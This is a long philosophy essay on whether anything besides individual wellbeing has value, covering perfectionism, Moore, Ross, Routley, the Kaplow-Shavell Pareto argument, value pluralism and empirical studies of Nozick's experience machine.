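Perfectionists reply that liberal states already favour some ways of living over others. A government has to decide what schools teach, who can marry and which days are public holidays. Teaching every child to question authority, for example, makes it harder for parents to bring up obedient believers.

Liberals usually answer that the state should be neutral in its reasons, even though its laws cannot affect everyone equally. A city may close roads on a Sunday for urgent repairs, even if this inconveniences churchgoers, as long as its reason isn't disapproval of church. This standard is clear and useful, but some policies are hard to justify by it. A government can defend a sewage works without saying how people should live, but it will find it harder to defend a subsidy for opera without claiming that opera is worth having.

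Rawls's theory faces a similar difficulty. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods are not equally useful for every way of life. More income and opportunity help an ambitious lawyer more than they help someone who wants to live in a community with shared property and few outside contacts. A deeply religious woman may also refuse to choose principles from behind a veil that hides her faith, because she thinks her faith is the most important thing she knows. Rawls later accepted that no society can make room for every way of life, and tried to show that people with different beliefs could still support the same political principles.

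Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), based a more openly perfectionist view on freedom itself. He thought autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, and that they cannot lead autonomous lives without a range of worthwhile options. He therefore wanted the state to support good options and thought it could discourage bad ones. But he opposed using force against people who harm nobody, because force damages their autonomy.

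Raz and Nussbaum are right that freedom requires more than being left alone. But Raz's view requires officials to judge which options are worthwhile, and even gentle methods such as taxes and subsidies give them considerable power over how people live. It makes sense to limit that power even though perfect neutrality is impossible, just as a judge who cannot be perfectly impartial should still avoid hearing her brother's case.

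A man who objects to universities would have to pay for them under either Raz's theory or Rawls's. A follower of Raz would tell him that learning is worth supporting. A follower of Rawls would say that universities give people fair opportunities, which the man can value even if he thinks most of what they teach is worthless.

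## The case for ends that are not anyone's welfare

A mathematician might defend universities on the grounds that a deep theorem is worth proving even if nobody ever uses it, enjoys it or lives better for knowing it. Hedonists, desire theorists and most defenders of flourishing would disagree. They have different views about what benefits people, but they tend to agree that nothing is worth having unless it benefits somebody.

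Her claim is hard to test because theorems, forests and fair trials nearly always benefit someone. Philosophers therefore invent cases in which one thing changes while the amount of wellbeing stays the same. If one outcome still seems better, something besides wellbeing appears to matter.

### Beauty that nobody sees

Sidgwick thought no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if nobody could ever contemplate it. Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that he did consider it rational. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being will ever see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other a single heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that people ought to create it if they could not achieve a greater good.

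The case removes everyone who could benefit, but it is hard to imagine a landscape without seeing it in one's mind, and the heap of filth disgusts a reader who pictures it. It helps to ask how much pain someone would endure for the beautiful world. Suppose they could create it instead of the ugly one by enduring a day of toothache, and would then forget having done so. A person who would choose the beautiful world if it required no pain, but would not bear even a minute's pain for it, gives unseen beauty very little weight.

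Moore himself soon gave it very little weight. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he called its value "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), his later book *Ethics* (1912) implies that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness. In that book's final chapter, *Intrinsic Value*, he even described the view that nothing is good unless it contains some pleasure as "reasonable, and perhaps true".

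Moore still rejected hedonism after this retreat. Sidgwick had argued that a world without pleasure would have no value, so only pleasure has value. Moore answered with his principle of "organic unities", which holds that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that admiring an imaginary landscape is worth 3, and that a real landscape nobody sees is worth 0. When a person admires a real landscape, the combination may add a further 5, for a total of 8. In the same way, pleasure might be necessary for anything to have value and still supply only a small share of that value.

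Moore concluded that affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the greatest goods, and "the sole criterion of social progress". A civilisation that accepted this would judge its laws and industries by the friendships and the love of art and nature they made possible. John Maynard Keynes, who admired Moore's *Principia Ethica*, observed that its chief goods had little to do with action or achievement. Many people would also count these goods among the things that benefit a person. Most of what Moore valued therefore fits a theory of flourishing, and someone who wants an end beyond welfare needs a different argument.

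### Happiness in the wrong hands

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross compared two worlds with equal amounts of virtue and vice, and equal amounts of pleasure and pain. In the first world the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Ross thought the first world was clearly better, and concluded that happiness in proportion to virtue is a good in addition to happiness and virtue themselves.

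Suppose two worlds each contain one honest person and one cruel person. In one, the honest person's level of pleasure is 8 and the cruel person's is 2, and in the other these levels are swapped. Total pleasure is 10 in both. A hedonist who gives extra weight to the worse off also ranks the worlds equally, because the swap changes only who has each level. Ross's case therefore separates who deserves happiness from how much there is and how evenly people share it.

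Counting virtue as a benefit to the virtuous person may lead to an even worse result. Suppose honesty is worth 4 units of wellbeing to an honest person, and 6 units of pleasure can go either to him or to a cruel person. If the honest person gets the pleasure, he has 10 units of wellbeing and the cruel person has 0. If the cruel person gets it, the honest person has 4 and the cruel person has 6. The totals are equal, but a prioritarian must prefer the second outcome because it is better for the worse-off person. She would give the pleasure to the cruel person because he lacks the benefit of being honest.

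Welfarists can reply that societies have good reasons to teach people to care about desert, because rewards encourage honesty and punishments deter crime. Ross assumed these effects away, but people who have absorbed a feeling since childhood may still have it when asked to ignore the effects. This explains why people would share Ross's judgement even if it were mistaken, though it gives no independent reason to think the judgement is mistaken.

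Ross's view has consequences for real courts. Imagine an old murderer in prison who is no longer dangerous and whose release nobody outside would ever learn about. A welfarist should let him go, while someone who believes in desert has a reason to keep him there. Moore shared that belief but expressed it in a relatively humane way. Suppose the man's vice is worth −10 and his suffering −4, but the combination of vice and punishment adds 6. The total is −8, which is better than −10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, because the suffering still counts as −4, the right response to it mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with sorrow at the pain. The sum shows that belief in deserved punishment is coherent, but a critic will ask why anyone should accept that combining vice with punishment adds value.

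### The last man

In a 1973 paper, *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the only survivor of a worldwide collapse. Before he dies, this last man destroys every living thing he can, painlessly if necessary. He harms no other person, because nobody is left and nobody will come after him. Routley thought this was clearly wrong, and that an ethics concerned only with human beings could not explain why.

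The force of Routley's case depends on what the man destroys. If he kills animals, a utilitarian who counts their welfare can already object. If he fells a forest in which nothing can feel, someone might still say that he harms the trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for the idea that a plant's life can be good for the plant, although nobody would call a plant happy. On that view, the case shows that more beings have welfare, not that something other than welfare has value. A whole species or a rock formation would be a clearer example, since neither seems to have a life that goes well or badly.

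The case also combines a bad outcome with a bad character. Most people would think poorly of a man who spent his last days wrecking a forest. To judge the outcome alone, suppose he dies peacefully and lightning burns the same forest a week later. Anyone who regards the fire as an equal loss thinks the forest has final value. Anyone who minds the fire much less was probably judging the man. They may think he should have respected the forest, but not that its survival makes the universe better.

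For the same reason, the case gives only modest support to conservation laws. Governments can usually defend a national park by pointing to visitors, clean water or future medicines. They need Routley's argument mainly for places such as a deep-sea canyon that nobody will visit or study, and people's convictions are least certain about those places.

### Greatness and comfort

Nietzsche had also written about a "last man", but he meant the kind of person humanity might settle for. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the last men say they have invented happiness. They work a little because it passes the time, avoid wealth and poverty as too much trouble, and take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams.

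Such people would probably do well in a survey of life satisfaction. Nietzsche despised them because they no longer attempted anything great. In an early essay on the philosopher Schopenhauer, he had argued that humanity's task is to produce great individuals, and that an ordinary person gives her life the highest value by living for the sake of the rarest and most valuable individuals. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he added that every advance of the human type so far had come from great suffering, so abolishing suffering would also abolish greatness.

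The claim that great art requires suffering rests on poor evidence. Beethoven went on composing after he lost his hearing, but nobody remembers the composers whom illness or poverty stopped from writing. It is also a claim about means, so even if it is true, a hedonist can ask whether the pleasure the art gives to later generations outweighs the misery.

Nietzsche's claim about value is more interesting. Suppose the last men could replace every symphony with a shallow entertainment that improved their lives just as much. A welfarist would have no objection. Susan Wolf, by contrast, argues that the wellbeing great art produces cannot fully explain its value. Ben Bramble replies that critics of welfarism overlook how much art does for people, for example by leading them to other works or giving them something to share with friends. He is right that the benefits are larger than the pleasure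 of an evening's concert. That makes an equally beneficial replacement harder to imagine, but it does not explain why such a replacement would be just as valuable as the symphonies.

A society can value greatness without accepting Nietzsche's politics. He thought a healthy aristocracy would accept the sacrifice of large numbers of people for the aristocracy's benefit, which conflicts with any theory that gives ordinary people rights. A more moderate society might refuse to enslave anyone but still spend some of its wealth on observatories and opera houses, even if more comfortable housing would make its citizens slightly happier.

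### Dignity and fulfilment in God

Religious writers also deny that comfort is enough, but they usually place the highest end outside human achievement. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV asks what goal humanity should set itself and compares two building projects in the Bible. The builders of Babel wanted power and a name for themselves, and had a single language, technology and direction. When Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem, he gave each family a section and listened to their concerns. Leo thinks Babel sacrificed human dignity to efficiency.

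The goal he sets is the integral development of every human being. Since Paul VI's *Populorum Progressio* (1967), Catholic teaching has understood this as the development of each person and of the whole person. A country falls short of this goal if it makes most people richer by abandoning a minority, or if it gives everyone a good income but leaves them without education, friendship or the freedom to seek God.

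So far this is a theory of flourishing, but the Church also teaches that all human beings have equal dignity as creatures made in the image of God, however well or badly their lives go. A newborn child who will live for one painful week may add nothing to a society's total wellbeing, or even reduce it, but her dignity is the same as anyone else's. Dignity requires that people be treated in a certain way, much as Nozick's rights do, and is not something a government could produce more of. Many secular people also believe in equal dignity, but they need another basis for it. Kant's basis, the capacity to reason, does not obviously cover the newborn child.

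The encyclical also discusses transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. It contrasts this with an "authentic 'more than human'", which comes through grace, a gift from God that people cannot make for themselves. If this gift exists, it is presumably the best thing that could happen to a person, so an objective list theorist who believed in God could put it at the top of her list. Some believers go further and say that everything exists for the glory of God. But Sidgwick noticed that theologians generally recoil from the idea that human praise improves God's existence. If it does not, the glory of God is hard to treat as an end that people could promote by increasing it.

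Leo XIV describes technology as a deeply human activity that has greatly improved living conditions. His followers therefore need a way to tell a hearing implant from the kind of enhancement they oppose. The story of Babel suggests looking at the builders' motives, particularly pride and the wish to be self-sufficient. That test may work for a grand project, but a mother who wants to enhance her child's memory may be acting out of love.

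### The Pareto argument

Welfarists explain all these judgements by saying that people learn to value forests, just punishment and great music because such things usually improve somebody's life, and then continue to value them in imaginary cases where nobody benefits. Two American legal scholars, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, went further and argued that anyone who rejects welfarism must also reject the Pareto principle.

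Kaplow and Shavell published a proof in 2001 and defend it against critics in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004). The proof concerns methods that score complete descriptions of a society, with higher scores for better situations. If the score depends on something besides individuals' utilities and changes continuously with the amount of some good, the method will sometimes rank one situation above another even though everyone is better off in the second. ("Utility" here is a measure of how well off a person is, which economists usually infer from preferences.)

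One of their examples concerns two systems of criminal justice, *x* and *y*. Everyone fares equally well under both, but punishments always fit the crime under *x* and never do under *y*. If *F* is the score and *U*ᵢ is the utility of person *i*, the proof runs as follows:

1. Someone who believes in fitting punishment ranks *x* above *y*, although *U*ᵢ(*x*) = *U*ᵢ(*y*) for every person. Suppose *F*(*x*) = 100 and *F*(*y*) = 95. Every method that departs from welfarism must score at least one such pair unequally, since otherwise its scores would depend on utilities alone.
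2. Now give everyone under *y* slightly more of an ordinary good, such as £1 each, and call the new situation *y*⁺. Everyone is better off in *y*⁺ than in *y*, and therefore better off than in *x*.
3. By continuity, a small enough gift changes the score only slightly. Suppose *F*(*y*⁺) = 95.01.
4. The method therefore ranks *x* above *y*⁺, although everyone is better off in *y*⁺. This violates the Pareto principle.

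Kaplow and Shavell use the result against several common ideas, including rewarding people by merit, taxing people in similar positions alike, and judging policies by people's capabilities instead of their utilities. If the argument succeeds, it counts against Sen and Nussbaum, who defend the last of these.

### Which premise to refuse

In a comment under the same title, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the result for a single society with one fixed set of utility functions. But they pointed out that by welfarism, social choice theorists usually also mean that every society must combine utilities in the same way. One country might give great weight to its poorest citizens because their ancestors were slaves, while another, without that history, might simply add everyone's utility. Each could rank its own options by utility alone and obey the Pareto principle, even though their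 methods would differ because of their histories.

Kaplow and Shavell agree with this but call it irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who believes punishment should be deserved wants her own country's courts to consider guilt. If they ignored it, she would not be satisfied just because two countries weighed utilities differently. Kaplow and Shavell seem right about this. The comment corrects the scope of the theorem, but it does little for people who value desert or beauty within one society.

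An earlier paper by one of the three authors, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000), helps such people more. Howard Chang argues that logic requires neither continuity nor a second assumption, independence. Without continuity, a society could use fairness to break ties. If everyone fared equally well under *x* and *y*, it would choose *x* because it is fairer, but it would choose *y*⁺ over *x* if *y*⁺ gave everyone a penny more. This respects the Pareto principle, but fairness has almost no influence because exact ties hardly ever occur.

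Giving up continuity may not be enough to escape the theorem. Woo (2018) also considers continuity problematic, but reconstructs the theorem from a weaker assumption meant to prevent a method of evaluation from magnifying small errors. A jump from *x* to *y*⁺ over a penny would be worrying for that reason, since nobody can measure wellbeing to within a penny.

Chang's other proposal treats fairness as a right that people can waive, as Gibbard treated liberty. Society chooses the fairest option unless everyone prefers something else. This gives up independence, the assumption that the ranking of two options never depends on whether a third is available. In Sen's example, Prude waives his right not to read the book only if Lewd would otherwise read it. So the ranking of "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" reverses when "Lewd reads" is available.

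Such reversals, which Kaplow and Shavell call absurd, are common wherever people can bargain. A woman selling her house may reasonably accept an offer that she would refuse if another buyer were waiting. A stronger objection is that Chang's proposal gives unanimity too much weight. Unfairness counts for nothing when everyone prefers the unfair option, but one person's objection can make fairness the top priority again. Chang answers that a reasonable account of fairness would consider how badly people fare, so one rich man could not insist on a rule that left everyone else starving. That rules out the worst results, but the proposal still treats a preference shared by all 1,000 people in a group very differently from one shared by 999 of them.

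People can waive claims to fairness because fairness is something they owe one another. This does not help Moore or Routley, because nobody has a right to the beauty of an unseen canyon that they could waive. A pluralist who thinks the canyon has final value must reject the Pareto principle and admit that she would sometimes leave everyone slightly worse off to protect something that benefits no one.

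Rejecting the Pareto principle is less strange than it sounds. The principle seems obvious because people usually think of changes that make everyone better off and affect nothing else of value. The pluralist believes that some changes that benefit everyone also affect something else of value, so a welfarist who simply insists on the principle assumes what he needs to prove. How large a gain the pluralist must reject depends on how much weight she gives the other good. In the example about punishment, the conflict arises only when everyone's gains together add less than 5 to the score. Someone who agrees with the later Moore that unseen beauty has negligible value will reject only negligible gains. The theorem is most damaging to people who thought they could give fairness substantial weight and still accept every change that benefits everyone.

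### Whether wellbeing is one thing

The proof assumes that each person has a definite level of wellbeing. Moore's doubt about "good for" threatens that assumption. He held that goodness is a simple property, and that nothing can have it from one person's point of view and lack it from another's, just as an object cannot be square from only one point of view. He used this to argue against egoism. If a woman's pleasure is good, it is simply good, and everyone has as much reason to promote it as she does. Welfarism would then reduce to the claim that all good things occur in somebody's life.

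In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Crisp answers that Moore assumed what he wanted to prove, that "good" is the only concept needed to judge value. Crisp also describes the opposite approach, which drops "good" and keeps "good for". On this view, if a world contains one person with a worthwhile life, nothing in it is good in itself, but her life is good for her, and this may be a reason to bring that world about. This approach suits welfarists because it leaves no obvious way to say that a Vermeer alone in a universe makes that universe better. Moore's vocabulary suits their opponents for a similar reason, so the choice of words cannot settle the dispute. In 2025 Eden Lin published a further defence of "good for" in reply to Hurka.

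In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon accepted that good relationships and success in one's rational aims make a life better, but doubted that any theory could explain what unites such goods or how to compare them. He also thought people seldom need the general idea of wellbeing. If a man says he listens to a singer because he enjoys her music, he has given a complete reason, and he would sound odd if he added that enjoyment increases his wellbeing.

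Crisp replies that the addition sounds odd only because everyone already knows it. It would make sense to say it to an ascetic who thought enjoyment worthless. People also use the general idea when they ask whether a great achievement that brought years of discomfort would be worth it for them.

Scanlon argued further that if wellbeing were a single good, people would feel that a gain in one part of it made up for a loss in another. To him, giving up comfort now for health later feels like a sacrifice. Crisp reports that giving blood feels like a small sacrifice, because someone else benefits, but that going to the dentist feels like weighing one pain of his own against another. These two philosophers' reports do not prove much either way, though most people would probably recognise the difference Crisp describes.

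Scanlon and Crisp also disagree about helping others. Scanlon thought people have specific duties, such as relieving pain, but no general duty to promote wellbeing. Crisp points out that someone who cannot carry out every such duty has to compare the benefits. A charity choosing between pain relief and literacy classes, for instance, needs some idea of which would help people more. His replies show that wellbeing is a useful concept, which governments probably need even more than individuals do, but they do not show that it is the aim behind everything else. An astronomer may choose her research because the question is important, without asking whose life the answer will improve.

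### Deciding without a common measure

If she is right to choose that way, a society may have to weigh discoveries against happiness with no further aim to guide it. Sidgwick thought this was a reason to doubt that there could be several ultimate goods. Moore answered that philosophers should not sacrifice truth for unity and system.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, gave this pluralism its best-known political form in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He thought that people pursue many genuine ends, that these sometimes conflict, and that no society could fully realise all of them. A government may be right to restrict freedom to reduce poverty, but it should not pretend that the result is a higher kind of freedom, because something of value has still been lost. Berlin believed that people could understand ends very different from their own and recognise them as human ends,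 and he did not think that values were a matter of taste.

Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Joseph Raz suggested a test for this. Suppose a council can fund either a museum or a hospice, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, adding £1,000 to the museum's collection would make it the better choice. But the council would probably remain undecided, so the two were not equal. Critics can answer that the council may not know which is better, in which case another £1,000 would not end its doubt either. The test therefore shows that people often lack a precise ranking, but not whether one exists.

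Berlin thought the conflict between ends was a reason to value freedom of choice. But if no formula can tell a young man whether to become a monk or a soldier, somebody still has to decide, and a government could decide for him. Berlin's conclusion follows only if the young man has a claim to make such decisions about his own life.

Some decisions have to be collective, but pluralists can still reason about them. Suppose a council is choosing a site for a dam. Site A would flood a whole canyon and produce 100 megawatts, Site B would flood half of it and produce 60, and Site C would flood all of it and produce 70. If nothing else differs, the council can reject C without a common measure of value, because A produces more power for the same damage. It can also rule out any plan that violates a basic right, for example by seizing villagers' homes without compensation. To choose between A and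 B, it can ask what the extra 40 megawatts would do and what is in the other half of the canyon, which is easier than ranking nature against prosperity in general. If members still disagree, they can vote.

Published weights would also produce a decision, which a defender of a single aim might demand. But a council that thinks any exact weight would be arbitrary might first choose A, then switch to B because it thinks neither is better. A year later, it might switch from B to a version of A that produces only 95 megawatts, for the same reason. Each change seems permissible, but the council ends up with a worse plan than it started with. It can avoid this by recording the options it has given up and refusing any plan that is clearly worse than one of them.

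## Whether pleasant experience is enough for a good life

A hedonist can value a canyon that no one sees for its own sake, but must still hold that only pleasant experience makes a person's life go better. Desire theorists and defenders of flourishing disagree, and their best-known argument for half a century has been the experience machine thought experiment.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could give people any experience they liked by stimulating their brains. A customer would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library. Nobody would need her outside, since everyone else could plug in too. In a second version, published in 1989, friendly beings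 from another galaxy provide the machine, and she plugs in once for the rest of her life. She forgets making the choice, so her pleasure isn't reduced by knowing that the experiences aren't real.

Nozick thought people would refuse, and gave three reasons. They want to do things, not just to experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. He added that this last wish explains why people disagree so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality.

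He then imagined further machines to provide what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would make its user brave or kind, and a result machine would produce whatever results she would have achieved in the world herself. He still found them disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them.

Bramble (2016), in an article also called *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the argument in three lines:

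1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism were true, plugging in would be best for her, because the machine can supply more pleasure than any real life.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

The first premise is about what is good for people, not what they want. If nearly everyone refused the machine, that would show that people want more than pleasant experience. It would not by itself show that anything more is good for them, since people can want things that do them no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore recommends the more modest argument that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality for its own sake is that reality is good for them. That argument fails if there is a better explanation of why they care.

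Nozick denied that his case against the experience machine rested on desire. In 1989 he wrote that a connection to reality matters whether or not people want it, and that they want it because it matters. Desire theorists can say that the machine is bad for most people because most people want a real life, but they must also say that it is good for the minority who understand the offer and would prefer it. On Nozick's view, those people would be missing something too.

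He also gave an example that does not involve the machine. Few parents would wish their child a life whose satisfactions all depended on deception, in which critics only pretended to admire her paintings, her husband was secretly unfaithful and her children detested her. She would never find out, so a hedonist has to say that her life goes as well as if the admiration and love were real. Shelly Kagan later told a similar story about a deceived businessman. These cases are more persuasive than the machine because readers do not have to imagine giving up their own lives or trusting an unfamiliar technology.

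Nozick also objected that the total happiness in a life is not all that matters, because people care about how it changes over time. Suppose one life improves steadily from 2 to 8 on a scale of happiness while another declines steadily from 8 to 2, so that their totals are equal. Most people would prefer the life that improves, and Nozick thought they would give up a little happiness to get it. This counts against simply adding up happiness year by year, as Layard and De Neve do. It does not show that anything besides experience matters, because an improving life usually feels different from a declining one.

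### How hedonists reply

Some hedonists reject the second premise. Fred Feldman described a form of hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to a life when the person takes it in something true, so most of the pleasures in the machine would count for less. This gives the answer most people want, but it makes the value of a pleasure depend on facts outside the mind, so how a life feels is no longer all that matters. Others suggest that the machine would in effect kill its user, because it has to erase her memory of plugging in. Bramble answers that a man plugged in while he slept would have no such memory to erase, and life in the machine would still not seem the best life for him.

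More hedonists try to explain away the intuition behind the first premise. Matthew Silverstein argues that people who stay in touch with the world tend to be happier, so they come to want that contact for its own sake, and their intuitions about wellbeing reflect that desire. Roger Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about achievement would have been better hunters and earned food and status.

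Bramble asks how wanting reality for oneself would lead someone to feel that reality is good for people in general. He also asks which intuitions about wellbeing would remain if we explained them away like this. The second question is awkward for hedonists because, as Kahane points out, evolution can also explain the belief that pleasure is good.

### Huxley's happy society

Nozick's customer chooses the machine for herself, but in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a government has made a similar choice for everyone. The World State grows children in bottles and conditions each caste to enjoy the work it will do. Adults have easy pleasures and a drug called soma, which removes any remaining distress. The state has suppressed serious science, great literature and family life because they make people unstable. John, who grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare, tells one of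 the rulers that he wants poetry, danger and freedom, and accepts that he is claiming the right to be unhappy.

Unlike Nozick's customer, Huxley's citizens have real jobs and meet real people. Readers are disturbed instead because the pleasures are shallow, the state has manufactured its citizens' wants, and hardly anyone is free to live differently. Mill, Nussbaum and Kant would each have a different objection. The novel is therefore a powerful warning about governments that aim at contentment, but it is weaker evidence that pleasant experience is not enough, because a reader horrified by the World State may mainly be horrified by its tyranny. A hedonist can also object on her own grounds, since John's mother takes so much soma that her doctor expects it to kill her within a month or two.

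Layard and De Neve see nothing wrong in principle with a drug that improves people's mood and does no harm. This is convincing for a woman with depression who takes it and can enjoy her children again, since the drug helps her respond to good things that are really there. It is less convincing for a man who takes it to stop minding that his employer humiliates him. He has good reason to be upset, and the drug doesn't remove it. If the drug and workplace reform produced the same happiness over the long run, a government that aimed only at happiness would choose whichever was cheaper.

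Many people would accept such a drug for themselves. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered some participants a machine that would make nearly all their future experiences pleasurable, and others a daily pill that would do the same without damaging their health. Only 29% would plug into the machine, but 53% would take the pill. Both would give the same pleasure, so hedonists should value them equally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people prefer the pill partly because it is more familiar and partly because it leaves them in touch with the world. Only the second reason counts against hedonism, and the experiment does not separate the two.

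Another version offered the machine as an escape from a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences, and only 26% of participants accepted. This is surprisingly low, since many philosophers who reject hedonism would recommend the machine to someone facing a life of misery. Some participants may have been objecting to the tank and electrodes, regardless of the experiences on offer.

### Reversing the choice

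De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people refuse to enter the experience machine because they are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. He tested this by giving participants a scenario in which they were already inside. A man tells them that their brains were plugged in by mistake, and offers a choice between going back to real life and staying connected with no memory of the conversation.

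The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the participants were undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. Each version had 24 participants. In one, the visitor said that the participant was really a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and only 3 of the 24 chose reality. In another, the participant was really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, and half chose reality. When the visitor said nothing about the participant's real life, 54% chose reality.

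De Brigard explained these results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) reports that people typically value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. If the machine would give a woman 10 units of new pleasure and take away 6 units of what she enjoys now, she would gain overall. But if she gives the new pleasure only half its weight, it feels like 5 units, less than the 6 she would lose, so she refuses. Once she is inside, the same bias makes her reluctant to leave.

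Weijers supports this with evidence from ordinary choices. Researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, then offered to exchange it for the other. Only about 10% swapped, although they had received the gifts at random. In a study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable, expensive service and the other a cheaper, less reliable one. Around 60% of each group preferred the option labelled as their current service, and only 6% preferred the other group's.

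Comparing De Brigard's cases with Nozick's is what Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call a reversal test. The researcher switches which option is the status quo, and if people's preferences switch too, status quo bias is a likely cause. Preferences changed a lot in this case, but the prison version also made reality much less pleasant, so a pluralist who cares about both reality and pleasure could choose the machine without any bias.

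Status quo bias also fails to explain why some people chose to leave. When De Brigard's visitor said nothing about the real world, 13 of 24 people (54%) chose to give up everyone and everything they knew for a life they knew nothing about. Attachment to the familiar would have kept them in the machine, and nobody had promised them more pleasure outside, so reality itself probably attracted some of them. But the sample was small. In another version, the visitor warned that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% stayed, compared with 46% in the first version. About three people answering differently would account for that difference.

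In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again argues that people's reluctance to plug in has psychological causes such as status quo bias and risk aversion. He also discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. That example supports him less than it seems to, because people in Second Life know that they are in a virtual world and spend their time with other real people. Nozick thought that a tank in which everyone shared the same illusion would be objectionable, but less so than one in which each person was alone.

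### Removing the bias

Reversing the choice replaces a bias towards reality with a bias towards the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias instead. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students seven versions of the story, one per student. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

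About a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that Nozick's story had ruled out, such as the worry that the machine might break down or that other people depended on them. Weijers also discounted answers that called the machine scary or unnatural. This is unfair to some participants, because Nozick's third reason for refusing was that the machine confines its user to a man-made world.

In Weijers's least biased version, the students advised a stranger called Boris. He has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without ever noticing the switches, so neither is more familiar to him. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and the students had to say which would be best for him, ignoring everybody else. Of the 77 students, 42 (54.5%) chose the machine. The sample is so small that the margin of error is about 11 percentage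 points either way, so the result is best described as an even split.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of slides for a later talk, divides the change between Nozick's version and this one into three parts. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and making the two lives equally familiar for 12. The last step was aimed most directly at status quo bias, and it produced less than a third of the shift. Asking about a stranger may also have reduced the bias, but people may just be more willing to recommend pleasure to others than to choose it for themselves.

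Weijers concluded, reasonably, that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters. This removes an argument against hedonism that many textbooks had treated as decisive.

### When both lives are equally pleasant

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, notes that Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his real one, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could still recommend the machine. If she rated the pleasure at 9 in the machine and 6 in real life, and added 2 for contact with reality, life in the machine would still score higher, by 9 to 8. Choosing the machine is therefore consistent both with hedonism and with valuing reality somewhat less than a large gain in pleasure.

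Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose real life. Eight chose the machine, but seven of them either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no option to say the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland had considered this. He had asked participants to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. He also pointed out that people who saw no difference should have split roughly evenly between the two answers.

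A better objection is that in Rowland's version, people lose no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true therefore has a reason to choose the real life, because it might offer something else of value. Rowland's result is good evidence that most people think reality has, or might have, some value, but it does not show how much. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that someone living a real life can help other people, unlike someone in the machine, so moral approval may affect judgements about which life is better for Boris.

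Together, the two studies suggest that most people value reality but would give it up for enough pleasure, though neither study was designed to test this. When the lives were equally pleasant, 90% of people chose reality, and when the machine was much more pleasant, about 45% did. The comparison is rough because Rowland surveyed online workers, Weijers surveyed students, and their stories differed in other ways. A better experiment would keep the story fixed and raise the pleasure in the machine step by step, to find out how much pleasure people would give up to stay in the real world.

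### Reality or the people in it

Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's participants may have stayed in the machine to keep their relationships. He gave his own reversed story to a more varied group of people in two countries, emphasising that they would have to start a new life in reality. Of these, 71% chose to stay connected. Weijers tested Smith's idea in 2018 with American adults recruited online. In the first version, the participant could enter a machine that simulated improved versions of her favourite people, and 42% of 140 people said she should. The second version added that all her family and friends had already entered their own machines and that she would never be in contact with them again. This time, 68% of 101 people said she should enter.

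Weijers inferred that reality loses much of its appeal without existing relationships. He is probably right, but this helps hedonists less than it may seem to. Both versions offered the same simulated company. If only experience mattered, a real husband would be worth no more than a simulation that felt the same or better, and his absence from the real world would matter only because it made that world less pleasant. Some participants probably reasoned this way. Others may have cared about the real husband himself, which is a way of caring about reality. The survey does not show how many belonged to each group.

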